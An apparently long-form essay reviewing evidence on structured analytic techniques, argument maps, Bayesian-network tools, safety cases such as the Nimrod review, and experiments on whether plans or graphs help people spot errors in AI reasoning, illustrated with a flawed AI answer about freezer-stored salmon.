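Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argued in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* that the techniques could do harm in ways nobody was measuring.

Their first objection is that many biases have an opposite. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure of conclusions that turn out to be right 80% of the time, and so is overconfident by 10 points. If a technique lowers the analyst's confidence to 60%, the analyst becomes underconfident by 20 points, which doubles the error. Evaluators who check only whether overconfidence fell will still count the technique as a success.

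The second objection is that structured techniques may add noise, or random variation in judgement. They break a problem into parts on the assumption that people judge small questions more reliably than large ones. That can work if the errors are independent and tend to cancel out. But each part also gives people another chance to disagree about what a question means, and a crude rule for combining the answers can magnify their differences. Chang and colleagues suspected that breaking problems down would, on balance, make analysts' judgements less reliable, but noted that nobody had tested this.

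An experiment at MITRE, a US research organisation, lends some support to the worry about noise. *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism* tested a layout that separates a claim from its evidence and from the warrant, the reasoning that connects the two. Participants used the layout to evaluate and explain the arguments in two articles of about 2,000 words each. It helped with only one of the articles. Participants found the layouts difficult to produce, and their layouts of the same article varied greatly.

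### The case for a reviewable record

Many practitioners value the techniques for benefits that a test of accuracy would not measure. A group with a shared list of assumptions can see where its members disagree. Advocates told RAND that using a technique early could save time later, when colleagues edit the report and other offices have to agree to it. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that explicit assumptions, clear indicators and a record of the alternatives let a commander judge how robust an assessment is.

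In 2009, Heuer told the National Academies that he preferred to judge techniques by the quality of the analysis, because accuracy is hard to score when an analyst gives a probability rather than a yes or no. His preference is reasonable, since a report that puts the chance of a coup at 30% isn't necessarily wrong if the coup happens.

But a well-reasoned analysis can still reach an inaccurate conclusion. *Help improve reasoning evaluation in intelligence* calls an analysis well reasoned if its arguments establish its conclusion. The AI's answer about the freezer might do quite well by that definition, even though it rests on a misread log entry.

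Marcoci and colleagues identify three assumptions behind Directive 203: that its standards capture what good reasoning consists of, that people can apply them consistently, and that good reasoning is linked to accuracy. Their two experiments showed practical limits on how reliably people can use the standards to assess reports. The RAND review used the same standards, so another team of readers might have judged some of its 63 reports differently.

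Forecasting avoids part of the problem, because many forecasts with probabilities can be scored together once the outcomes are known. If events that analysts rate at 30% happen about 30% of the time, those probabilities are well calibrated. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue that analysts would make better judgements about the future if agencies brought structured techniques and forecasting methods closer together. They propose this combination without testing it, but it would at least produce judgements that someone could check.

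### New tools for reasoning in groups

The most ambitious attempt to improve the techniques was a research programme called CREATE (Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation). The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid four academic teams to build software that combined structured techniques with online collaboration. The programme ended in February 2020. The University of Melbourne's *Making big sense of big data* reported a budget of more than US$100 million.

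IARPA also arranged an independent experiment to compare all four systems with ordinary office software. The volunteers received little compensation, and the testers stopped early without any useful data because so many people dropped out, whichever system they were using. More people left during training when the training was longer. The remaining evidence comes mostly from the teams that built the tools.

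SWARM, a University of Melbourne platform, has group members write rival analyses of a problem, comment on one another's work and develop a report. Van Gelder, the philosopher who criticised the ACH matrix, was one of SWARM's leaders. He told GCN (2017) that the aim was a well-reasoned analysis rather than consensus, and that the approach "requires ongoing disagreement".

Van Gelder, Kruger and colleagues (2020), in *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques*, tested the SWARM platform with professional analysts. Groups using SWARM produced better-reasoned reports than the analysts produced with their organisations' usual tools and methods. The difference was 1.37 standard deviations, which is very large for research of this kind. If scores follow a bell curve, the average SWARM report would be better than about 91% of the ordinary ones. However, the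 study measured the quality of the reasoning, not whether the conclusions were correct. SWARM also changed both how people worked together and what method they followed, so the improvement can't be attributed to the method alone.

About 100 researchers later used SWARM to analyse how Australia might relax its COVID-19 restrictions. In April 2020, after three weeks, they delivered a report to the health minister and the chief medical officer. This shows that a large group can use the platform under pressure, but not that the group's advice was better than a conventional committee's would have been.

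A team led from Syracuse University suspected that existing techniques were too rigid, so it built TRACE, a tool that supports people's reasoning without making them follow a set sequence of steps. The team compared TRACE with unaided reasoning and with a fixed-order technique. The participants were Americans with at least a bachelor's degree, recruited online. Those who used TRACE reasoned best.

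The fixed technique resembled ACH but had no matrix and let people count supporting evidence, so the result doesn't show that TRACE is better than ACH itself. It suggests that a fixed order of steps can itself be a burden. Designers of AI output could therefore let an overseer start with the most doubtful claim instead of making everyone read a table from top to bottom.

A team led from Monash University developed BARD, a more mathematical technique. Users build a Bayesian network by choosing the relevant events, drawing arrows from causes to effects and entering the probabilities. The software then calculates the resulting probabilities, and the users write a report.

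The calculation helps most where intuition fails. Suppose a refrigerant leak and an open door each occur on one night in a hundred, independently, and that either is enough to warm the freezer but nothing else can. If the freezer is warm, each cause is about 50% likely. Once the manager learns that the door was open, the probability of a leak should drop back to 1%, because the open door fully explains the warmth. Psychologists call this explaining away, and people tend to find the adjustment difficult, whereas a Bayesian network makes it automatically.

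BARD also has people collaborate through a version of the Delphi method, in which group members comment anonymously and revise their answers after seeing other people's. Each person has to complete a step alone before seeing anyone else's work on it. That should preserve some of the independent thinking that face-to-face discussion can suppress.

*Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) reports an experiment that began with 256 people. The researchers randomly assigned 58 to work alone with Google's office software and put the rest into 25 BARD teams. Over five weeks, participants worked on three problems, two of which involved explaining away and evidence from overlapping sources. Markers gave points for correct probabilities and for specific observations in the written justification. The BARD teams did better on every problem, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations of the individuals' scores. About half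 the participants in each condition had dropped out by the end, although most of the teams remained.

The researchers also ran a small test of whether a structured layout makes work look better to markers. BARD reports followed a template and the others didn't, so the researchers made some reports of each kind look like the other kind and had markers score both versions. Across 30 pairs, the researchers detected no effect of format on the marks. But these markers had a list of specific points to look for, which an overseer reading an AI's answer usually lacks.

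### Layout, collaboration or calculation?

The BARD experiment compared BARD teams with individuals, not with teams using ordinary software, so some of the advantage could have come from having more people. On average, 5.2 members of each team took part each week. If five people of equal ability each wrote a report without any special tool, and the team always recognised the best one, its score would average about 1.2 standard deviations above a typical individual's. Real teams can't pick the best report that reliably, but selection alone might still account for a good part of the gain.

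In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, individuals used a version of BARD without collaborating, while a control group used Microsoft Word and general advice on critical thinking.

| Comparison | Points earned with BARD | Points earned without BARD | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals with BARD and individuals without | 48% | 32% | 0.8 |
| Teams with BARD and individuals without | 41% | 17% | 1.7 |

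The researchers take the doubling of the effect as some evidence that collaboration adds to the benefit of building a network, but the effect is larger mainly because the second control group did so badly. The teams earned a smaller share of the points than the people who had used BARD alone. The individuals in the earlier experiment worked in a laboratory and could earn substantial bonuses for good answers, which may explain why they did better in both conditions. The two experiments also shared only two of their three problems.

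A third experiment provides better evidence for collaboration. People chose the events and arrows for a network, saw alternatives presented as their teammates' work, and then revised their own networks, which improved by 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations. But the researchers had selected the alternatives from earlier participants' work, so a real team's suggestions might have been less helpful.

The software's calculations probably explain much of the benefit to individuals. When the researchers counted only the answers to explicit questions and ignored the written justifications, the effect of using BARD alone rose from 0.8 to 1.4. The problems also suited the software unusually well because they supplied exact probabilities. Someone investigating a real freezer would have to estimate those probabilities before the software could calculate anything. The BARD team names estimating probabilities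 as a priority for future tests.

BARD's report template may also have raised scores, because it reminded people to state their hypotheses and starting probabilities. Stating these can earn points, and a person working on a blank page might forget to do it. No experiment from the programme isolated the template's effect, and none tested whether people would find a mistake in a finished network.

A network won't necessarily expose such a mistake. The researchers compare BARD to a calculator, which combines numbers correctly even when someone has entered the wrong ones. If an AI records the freezer door as closed, a Bayesian network will confidently rule out the true cause. BARD also included a simple AI tool that wrote explanations of the network for users to adapt. The tool seems to have had little effect on the reports' quality, and the researchers now think a more interactive mix of pictures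 and words would work better.

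## Do argument maps help people judge arguments?

An argument map needs only claims and the links between them, so people can use it when they don't have good probability estimates for every event, which a Bayesian network like those built in BARD requires. A map also lets people attach a doubt to the claim it affects, which van Gelder found missing from the ACH matrix. If the manager doubts the door sensor, for example, she can attach that doubt to the claim that relies on it.

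### Mapping a short paragraph

Suppose the manager has shut the freezer door and the temperature is back to normal by the evening. She asks the AI model whether she can still serve the salmon, and it replies:

> The salmon is safe to serve. It is at −18 °C, and fish kept at −18 °C does not spoil. It also looks and smells normal. The freezer did warm up overnight, but the salmon was on the bottom shelf, where the air is coldest.

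Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, describe a common way to draw an argument map. Each box holds one claim, with the main claim at the top. A green bracket labelled "because" joins claims into a reason, and a red bracket labelled "however" joins them into an objection. Claims that need each other to support the conclusion belong to the same reason, while claims that support it independently are separate reasons. A dashed border marks an unstated assumption.

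The main claim here is that the salmon is safe. The temperature of the fish supports this only in combination with the rule about −18 °C, so the two belong together. The look and smell of the fish would count in its favour even if nobody had measured the temperature, so they form a separate reason. The mapmaker then asks what else each reason needs in order to work, and adds the missing assumptions:

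- The salmon is safe to serve.
  - Because:
    - the salmon is at −18 °C now
    - fish kept at −18 °C does not spoil
    - (unstated) the salmon stayed at −18 °C all night
      - However:
        - the freezer warmed up overnight
          - However:
            - the salmon was on the bottom shelf
            - the air is coldest on the bottom shelf
            - (unstated) the bottom shelf stayed at −18 °C
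  - Because:
    - the salmon looks and smells normal
    - (unstated) fish that looks and smells normal is safe to eat

The error is in the first reason. The model's answer goes from "is at −18 °C" to "kept at −18 °C", but this evening's temperature doesn't show how cold the freezer was last night. The door stood open until morning, so the assumption that connects the two claims is almost certainly false. The point about the bottom shelf doesn't fix this, because the coldest air in a warm freezer may still be far too warm. The paragraph mentions the warm night last, which makes it sound like a problem the model has already dealt with, while the map puts it directly under the assumption it casts doubt on.

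The grouping also shows how much a false claim weakens the argument. If the manager is 95% sure of each stated claim in the first reason but only 5% sure of the unstated one, she can be at most 5% sure that all three are true. The second reason could still support the conclusion without the first, so she has to check it too. That reason also fails, because harmful bacteria can grow on fish without changing how it looks or smells.

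However, the map exposes the error only because somebody wrote down the missing assumption. A model could leave unstated assumptions out of the map, and the remaining claims might all be true.

Finding the structure of an argument takes skill. Even philosophers can find it surprisingly difficult to map the reasoning in a short text, according to *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015). Most research on argument maps has therefore looked at what students learn from practising mapping.

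### What students gain from a mapping course

Van Gelder combined 26 studies, many of them unpublished, of one-semester courses based on argument mapping in Australia, Europe and the United States. Students took a critical-thinking test before and after each course, and their scores rose by about 0.7 standard deviations on average. In the 15 studies of the most intensive courses, which had a lot of homework and instructors who were good at mapping, the average gain was 0.85.

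Some of that gain would have happened anyway. Van Gelder cites an estimate that students improve by about 0.11 over a semester from growing older and being at university, which leaves about 0.6 for the mapping courses. Students who take a similar test twice may also do better because they know what to expect, and they may try harder on one test than the other. Van Gelder acknowledges that nobody had run a large trial that randomly assigned students to a mapping course or a similar course without maps.

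Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical thinking as an instructional goal* summarises a meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues (2015) of critical-thinking teaching in general. Across 341 results, the average benefit was 0.30 standard deviations. Van Gelder's figure for mapping is not directly comparable, though it is more than twice as large, because it measures improvement in the same students over time. Abrami and colleagues relied on experimental and quasi-experimental studies, which typically compare students who received the teaching with others who didn't.

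The seminar study by Cullen and colleagues allows a closer comparison because it had a control group. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students at Princeton took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped arguments from philosophy papers. The researchers recruited 56 other Princeton first-years as controls, mainly students who had wanted to take the seminar but had not got a place. Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which American law schools use to select students, at the start and end of the semester.

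The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and the control students answered 0.5 more. Cullen and colleagues report this difference as 0.71 standard deviations, using the standard deviation of the students' improvements. The standard deviation of the students' first scores was larger, at 4.1 questions, and using it instead gives a difference of about 0.52.

The seminar students also started 1.5 questions behind, and students with low first scores tended to improve more. After the researchers adjusted for this, the seminar's advantage was 1.5 questions, or about 0.37 of the spread in first scores. That is still a worthwhile gain on a demanding test, but it is much closer to the 0.30 for critical-thinking teaching in general.

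| Comparison | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Mapping courses, same students before and after | 0.7 |
| Intensive mapping courses, same students before and after | 0.85 |
| Princeton seminar and control group, as reported | 0.71 |
| Princeton seminar and control group, adjusted and measured against first scores | about 0.37 |
| Critical-thinking teaching in general | 0.30 |
| Teaching that combines discussion, realistic problems and mentoring | 0.57 |

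Cullen and colleagues also compared essays that 15 seminar students and 44 students from a large introductory philosophy course wrote about the same readings. The grader didn't know which group each student belonged to. The seminar essays were better organised, described the arguments more accurately and showed more understanding, with an overall advantage of 0.87 standard deviations. With only 15 seminar essays, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 1.48.

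### The maps or the teaching?

The Princeton students put in roughly 100 hours over the semester to make these gains, with about five and a half hours a week on problem sets on top of a typical three-hour class. They worked in groups of two or three while three instructors went around a class of 15. They received comments on their draft maps, revised them, and then received detailed comments on the finished versions.

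The control students took ordinary Princeton courses and had no special training in analysing arguments, so the study can't separate the effect of the maps from that of the practice and feedback, as Cullen and colleagues acknowledge. A second group that spent 100 hours analysing the same papers in prose, with the same instructors, might have improved just as much. When they published the study, the researchers were running laboratory experiments to compare diagrams with matching prose.

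The last row of the table gives some reason to suspect that the teaching accounts for much of the benefit. It comes from 19 results in the meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues, for courses that combined discussion, realistic problems and mentoring. The Princeton seminar had all three as well as its maps. Hitchcock (2017), in *The Effectiveness of Instruction in Critical Thinking*, found the largest improvements mainly in courses built around mapping software, but also noted evidence that the best method may be to combine a trained instructor, a real problem to work on and plenty of coaching.

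Eva van der Brugge worked on the Princeton study and on an earlier project in Melbourne, which had mixed results. In her doctoral thesis, *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking* (2018), she concludes that the case for mapping is clearer than for any other method of teaching critical thinking, but that it probably works by helping people teach. This is plausible, because a map shows an instructor exactly where a student has misunderstood an argument, while vague wording in an essay can hide the same confusion.

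Van der Brugge also argues that researchers haven't defined critical thinking clearly enough to measure it, and that most tests of it don't meet ordinary standards for psychological tests. Even when a test gives consistent scores, it may measure little more than intelligence or careful reading. She suggests giving up the broad idea of critical thinking and instead teaching people to read well and understand the basic structure of arguments.

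The choice of test can greatly affect the results. Most earlier mapping studies used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test. Cullen and colleagues point out that its two versions differ in difficulty and share some questions, so students may remember answers from the first sitting. In other recent studies where students took both this test and LSAT questions, the effects on the LSAT questions were a third as large. If the same ratio applied to all the courses in van Gelder's analysis, the average gain would fall from 0.7 to about 0.23.

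More recent research hasn't settled the question. *Charting the field* (Chang, Lin and Hwang, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of argument maps and similar diagrams in higher education. Thirty-four of the studies used quasi-experimental designs, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. The tests also varied so much between studies that the reviewers could not draw firm conclusions about how well the tools work.

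The students in the Princeton study learned by drawing maps, but the LSAT questions they did better on were in ordinary prose. This may be the study's most relevant feature for someone overseeing AI, because it means a company could train its overseers to map arguments without changing the format of the AI's answers. The training would take many hours of practice and skilled instructors, who van Gelder says are in short supply.

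### Reading a map that someone else drew

An overseer who receives a finished map gets none of this practice. Several experiments by Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart are closer to the overseer's situation, because they gave students a ready-made map and compared it with the same argument in prose.

*The evaluation of argument mapping as a learning tool* (2010) gave 400 students ten minutes to study an argument about whether computers can think. Some read it as text and others as a map, in colour or black and white. The students who read maps remembered more of the argument but did not understand it better.

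The researchers found the same pattern in the first experiment of *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* (2013), in which 131 students studied a 30-claim version of the argument. To test memory, they showed students some of the claims and asked them to fill in the reasons or objections for each. Map readers averaged about 7.2 out of 28, and text readers about 5.2.

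In the comprehension test, participants judged whether each of 12 claims from the argument supported or opposed the idea that computers can think. Someone who guessed every answer would score 6 on average. Text readers scored about 7.2 and map readers about 6.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the map's true effect is between a loss of 1.5 points and a gain of 0.2. The map is therefore unlikely to improve comprehension much, at least after ten minutes of study.

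This is surprising because argument maps are meant to make these relationships clear. One possible explanation is that each label shows how a claim bears on the box above it, not on the main claim. In the salmon map, the claim about the bottom shelf appears under "however", but it supports the view that the salmon is safe, because it answers an objection. A reader has to trace the whole branch to work this out. Dwyer and colleagues suggest that the students may have focused on memorising the claims because they knew they would be tested, and that readers may need some training in mapping before maps improve their understanding.

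The students also had to answer from memory, whereas the freezer manager can look at the map while she decides. The map might therefore be more useful to her than it was to them, but the improvement in memory matters less.

Even the advantage in memory faded. In a second experiment, 286 students had 15 minutes to study an argument about whether aggression has biological causes. They took a memory test straight away, and 199 of them took it again a week later.

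| Memory score, out of 24 | Text | Map |
|---|---|---|
| 30 claims, straight away | 7.8 | 10.8 |
| 30 claims, a week later | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| 50 claims, straight away | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| 50 claims, a week later | 3.9 | 4.1 |

After a week, the difference between maps and text was small enough to be due to chance. Nearly half of those who had read the larger map did not come back, so the last row is especially uncertain. In both formats, students who studied 50 claims remembered less than those who studied 30. Maps therefore do not remove the difficulty of long arguments, and an AI agent's account of a day's work could easily contain hundreds of claims.

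In a third experiment, students summarised, outlined or mapped an argument themselves. *Charting the field* reports that those who made maps or outlines recalled more than those who only wrote summaries. An outline has no boxes or arrows, so part of the benefit may come from deciding how the claims fit together.

### Building and studying concept maps

Research on concept maps has compared building and reading on a much larger scale. A concept map may just show that ocean acidification slows the growth of coral reefs, without arguing for it. Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning with concept maps* (2023) summarizes a meta-analysis of 142 comparisons between learning with concept maps and learning in other ways, with almost 12,000 participants in total.

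Students who built their own maps outperformed their comparison groups by 0.72 standard deviations on average, and students who studied finished maps did so by 0.43. But the comparison groups differed. Researchers most often compared building a map with attending a lecture or discussion, where a student can listen passively, and they usually compared studying a map with studying a text.

A fairer test compares each activity with its nearest equivalent:

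| Activity | Compared with | Advantage of the map, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Building a map | Writing a text | 0.48 |
| Studying a map | Studying a text | 0.29 |

Building argument maps still helps people more than studying finished ones, but the gap falls from 0.29 to 0.19, and the figure for building is based on only ten comparisons. The evidence therefore favours building maps less strongly than the headline figures suggest, and it also indicates that people can learn something from finished maps.

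How much people learn from studying argument maps depends on who they are. Maps helped schoolchildren a great deal but gave university students an advantage of only 0.32 standard deviations. The average advantage was 0.25 in the United States and Canada, where most participants lived, which means the typical map reader there would score higher than about 60% of the comparison group. Finished maps also seem to help most when readers know little about the subject or have weaker verbal skills, so an overseer who is new to a field might gain more from a map than an expert would.

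### Would readers notice a mistake?

These studies mostly tested whether people had learned correct material. The tests in Nesbit and Adesope's earlier meta-analysis, *Learning With Concept and Knowledge Maps* (2006), measured recall and transfer, which is the ability to apply what one has learned to something new. Dwyer and colleagues measured recall and comprehension. They did not ask people to find a planted error in any of their map-reading experiments.

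That matters because remembering an argument and judging it are different skills. A manager could remember every claim in the model's paragraph about the salmon and still make the mistake of serving the fish. If a map makes claims easier to remember, it presumably does so for false claims too.

The closest thing to a test of error detection comes from the teaching research. In some LSAT logical reasoning questions, test-takers read a short argument and identify what is wrong with it. The Princeton students' total scores improved, but Cullen and colleagues did not report results for those questions separately. Test-takers also know that each of these arguments contains a flaw, while an overseer doesn't know in advance whether there is one, so the questions can't show whether someone would raise false alarms about sound arguments.

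A direct test would show people a mix of sound and faulty arguments, half as maps and half as prose. Researchers have begun to run such experiments on AI-generated reasoning.

### Using AI to help people make maps

Software could supply some of the feedback that human instructors don't have time to give. *Improving critical thinking using web based argument mapping exercises with automated feedback* (Butchart, Forster and colleagues, 2009) described a program that commented on students' maps as they built them. Van Gelder later named automated feedback as one of the main things mapping courses needed to produce larger gains.

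Language models make this much easier, because they can respond to an argument on almost any topic. *Charting the field* has little information on how well this works, because the reviewers searched for studies in February 2024. The small trial of GroundWork did not measure error detection.

Research on building and reading argument maps suggests that it matters which part of the work the model does. If the model draws the whole map, the person only reads it, like Dwyer's map readers. If the person draws the map and the model supplies questions about what would have to be true for a reason to work, the person still has to think about how the claims fit together. In the salmon example, such a question would probably have led the manager to the missing assumption. But a model that left the assumption out of its own answer might also leave it out of its questions, so she may do better to get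 them from a different model or a colleague.

### When a structured argument fails

For decades, engineers have used structured arguments called safety cases in work where mistakes can kill people. A safety case argues from evidence that a system, such as a railway, a power station or an aircraft, is acceptably safe to operate. Engineers often draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main safety claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. The people who approve the system read an argument that someone else has built, much as an overseer reads an AI's argument.

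On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The year before, its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had finished a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), commissioned by the British government, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers.

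Haddon-Cave, by then a judge, went over the failures again in a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The manufacturer took four years over the safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds. The engineers and crews who worked with the aircraft had no part in it, and very few of them knew it existed. The safety case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the part of the aircraft where fuel could meet hot pipes. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

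Some warning signs were in the analysis itself. The Review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, says BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". According to Haddon-Cave, the hazard that destroyed the aircraft was among those nobody had properly dealt with. A reviewer who only counted the unfinished entries would have had good reason to refuse to sign.

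The Review blames the attitude of the people involved for much of this. They assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. An overseer who has seen an AI model give a hundred good answers could easily start to treat its reasoning the same way.

Haddon-Cave also had doubts about the diagrams. Because the main claim in a safety case is that the system is safe, the people drawing the diagram may look for ways to support that claim instead of asking whether it is true. He had seen diagrams yards long, and warned that there is "a false comfort in complexity". He endorsed a list of common traps by Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York. One is the "illusion of pictures", in which coloured, hyperlinked diagrams dazzle both their makers and their readers. Another is a shortage of people who can challenge a safety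 argument, as opposed to writing one.

Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases. He called them invaluable when used properly, and blamed the Nimrod failure on how people had produced and reviewed its safety case. He recommended that the armed forces write their own, keep them short, and give a major role to the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

This defence has a lot of merit. No layout can make a reviewer read it, and a plain written report by the same people would probably have missed the same dangers. An inquiry into one crash also can't show how many accidents other safety cases have prevented. But Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally, and an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard many of the same complaints. If organisations under pressure often use a format badly, that is a weakness of the format in practice, even if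 it works well when people use it carefully.

Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that people would think about managing risks instead of assuming safety. Kelly and his colleague John McDermid similarly argued that people writing a safety case should claim that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and should identify where more work is needed. In the same way, the manager could ask the model to list the ways the salmon might have become unsafe, such as a night in a warm freezer, and give any evidence that rules out each one, instead of asking it to argue that the salmon is safe.

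## Do people find more errors when an AI's reasoning is shown as plans or graphs?

The map-reading experiments in education left open whether maps help people catch mistakes. Three teams have since tested this with reasoning from AI models, with conflicting results. One found plain text worked best, another found graphs worked best, and the third found that graphs helped people with verbal puzzles but hindered them with visual ones.

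### Six versions of one solution

Lim and colleagues compared six formats that researchers had originally developed to make models more accurate, not to help readers. Suppose the freezer manager has four boxes of 12 salmon fillets, throws away five fillets and asks a model how many are left. The right answer is 43, but the model works out 4 × 12 as 46. The six formats would look roughly like this:

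- **Direct answer:** 41 fillets are left.
- **Chain of thought:** Four boxes of 12 fillets make 46. Throwing away 5 leaves 41.
- **Self-consistency:** Several chains of thought, with a note of how many reach the same answer.
- **Plan-and-Solve:** First find the total, then subtract the fillets thrown away. The total is 4 × 12 = 46. Subtracting 5 leaves 41.
- **Least-to-Most:** How many fillets were there at first? 4 × 12 = 46. How many are left? We already know there were 46, so 46 − 5 = 41.
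- **Buffer of Thoughts:** This is a problem about removing items from a stock. The amount left is boxes × items per box − items removed. Here that is 46 − 5 = 41.

The researchers had GPT-5 solve arithmetic problems, logic puzzles and factual questions in all six formats. They kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 got right every time. The solutions averaged fewer than four steps. Fifty people from university classes then looked for errors. Each person saw a single problem in all six formats, with an error planted in some of the versions.

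| Format | Hits | False alarms | Named the right step | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 (96%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 2.9 |
| Chain of thought | 22 of 24 (92%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2.8 |
| Self-consistency | 43 of 46 (93%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73%) | 2.7 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 23 of 24 (96%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 2.6 |
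| Least-to-Most | 24 of 26 (92%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 2.2 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 26 of 27 (96%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 2.7 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that a plain chain of thought supports checking best. With it, people raised fewer false alarms and were better at locating errors. But people caught nearly every planted error in every format, and the chain of thought had the lowest hit rate, by a margin of one or two people.

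The false-alarm rates are weak evidence of a difference between formats. Least-to-Most led to five false alarms and the chain of thought to two, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. The rates also come from different mixtures of problems, because the researchers planted errors in the factual questions only for Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts. Values calculated here from the published counts suggest that Plan-and-Solve mainly made people readier to object, since its *d′* is close to that of the chain of thought but its criterion is −0.43 compared with 0.02.

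The difference between the chain of thought and Plan-and-Solve in how often people located the error is harder to attribute to chance. The published rates leave out people who suspected an error but couldn't say where it was. If we count everyone who saw a faulty version, 88% found the faulty step with the chain of thought, 73% with Least-to-Most and 50% with Plan-and-Solve.

People located the error least often in Plan-and-Solve and Buffer of Thoughts, which both put a general method before the calculation. A reader who senses that something is wrong can then blame either the method or the step that applies it. But only six solutions in each of the chain-of-thought and Plan-and-Solve formats contained a planted error, and about four people saw each one, so two or three confusing solutions could account for much of the gap between these formats. Answers to a follow-up question about the kind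 of error are weak evidence of this. None of the 12 people who found the faulty step in Plan-and-Solve chose the kind that the researchers had recorded, compared with 10 of 21 for chain of thought.

The biggest difficulty with this study is that each person saw the same problem six times. If one version has 48 fillets where another has 46, the reader can tell that one is wrong without following the reasoning in either. This may be why people did so well even with the direct answer, which gives them almost nothing to check. An overseer could also compare versions by asking a model to solve a problem several times, but a real misunderstanding is more likely than a planted error to appear in every version.

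The experiment also tested whether the formats' extra headings and stages make the structure of the reasoning clearer. Participants read reasoning about a different problem and picked the step that mattered most for the answer. They agreed with each other less when they read Least-to-Most (0.19) or Buffer of Thoughts (0.11) than when they read the chain of thought (0.30), on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Slightly more people noticed a change of approach in Plan-and-Solve (60%) and Buffer of Thoughts (64%) than in the chain of thought (58%), but the differences were small.

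### Graphs with colours, summaries and buttons

Zhou and colleagues had 125 undergraduates check solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student used one format throughout. One group read plain text, and the others used interactive displays that showed the solution as text, lines of simplified computer code, or a graph. In the graph, boxes held the quantities and arrows showed how one led to another. For the salmon problem, boxes for "4 boxes" and "12 per box" would lead to "46 fillets", and that box and "5 thrown away" would lead to "41 left".

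| Format | Correct verdicts | Named the right step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

People gave significantly more correct verdicts and were better at locating errors with all three interactive formats than with plain text. The three formats did not differ significantly from one another, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to the graph itself. All three also put the problem beside the solution, summarised the important numbers, gave each variable its own colour and had buttons for moving through the steps.

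The interactive text had these features without the graph. It accounts for 7 points of the graph's 12-point advantage in verdicts and 13 points of its 19-point advantage in locating errors. The rest may come from the boxes and arrows or from chance. Designers of displays for overseers have good reason to try a summary and consistent colours before diagrams.

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected all of them unread would have scored higher than any of the four groups. Each group also gave only about 31 verdicts on correct solutions, far too few for a reliable false-alarm rate. But the published scores limit what each group's hit rate, the share of faulty solutions it caught, could have been. The graph group's hit rate must have been between 84%, if every student accepted the one correct solution, and 95%, if every student rejected it. The same calculation gives 71%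 to 82% for the plain-text group. These ranges don't overlap, so the graph group must have caught more errors than the plain-text group.

The localisation results suggest that students using the graph followed the reasoning better and weren't just more suspicious. Suspicion alone wouldn't tell them where the error was, and guessing among four to seven steps would be right about one time in five.

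The paper reports the same test result, H(3) = 13.12 and *p* = 0.004, for verdicts, localisation and time. Three different measures would almost never give identical values, so at least two of these results are probably copying errors. The comparisons between pairs of formats have their own figures, which support the findings on verdicts and localisation but show no significant difference in time.

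The solutions covered nine kinds of error, including miscalculations, missing steps and invented facts. The formats did not differ significantly for any single kind. This is only weak evidence that they perform equally, because each student saw each kind only once.

### Graphs and text with the same content

Wang and colleagues made the fairest comparison between text and graphs. They had GPT-5.4 build an argument map for each question, then turned each map into both a text with headings and bullet points and an interactive graph. The graph shortened each statement to a few words, but readers could hover over a box to see the whole statement. They could also open or close branches.

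The participants were 204 American adults recruited online, who could earn a bonus for accurate answers. Each person saw the AI's reasoning as either text or graphs, and worked on either verbal or visual puzzles. In the hard verbal puzzles, they had to put seven objects in order from clues or track seven objects through a series of swaps. In the visual puzzles, they had to find the pattern in a grid of shapes and choose the missing piece. For each of 15 questions, they gave an answer, saw the AI's reasoning and then gave a final answer. In five of the 15, the reasoning supported a wrong answer.

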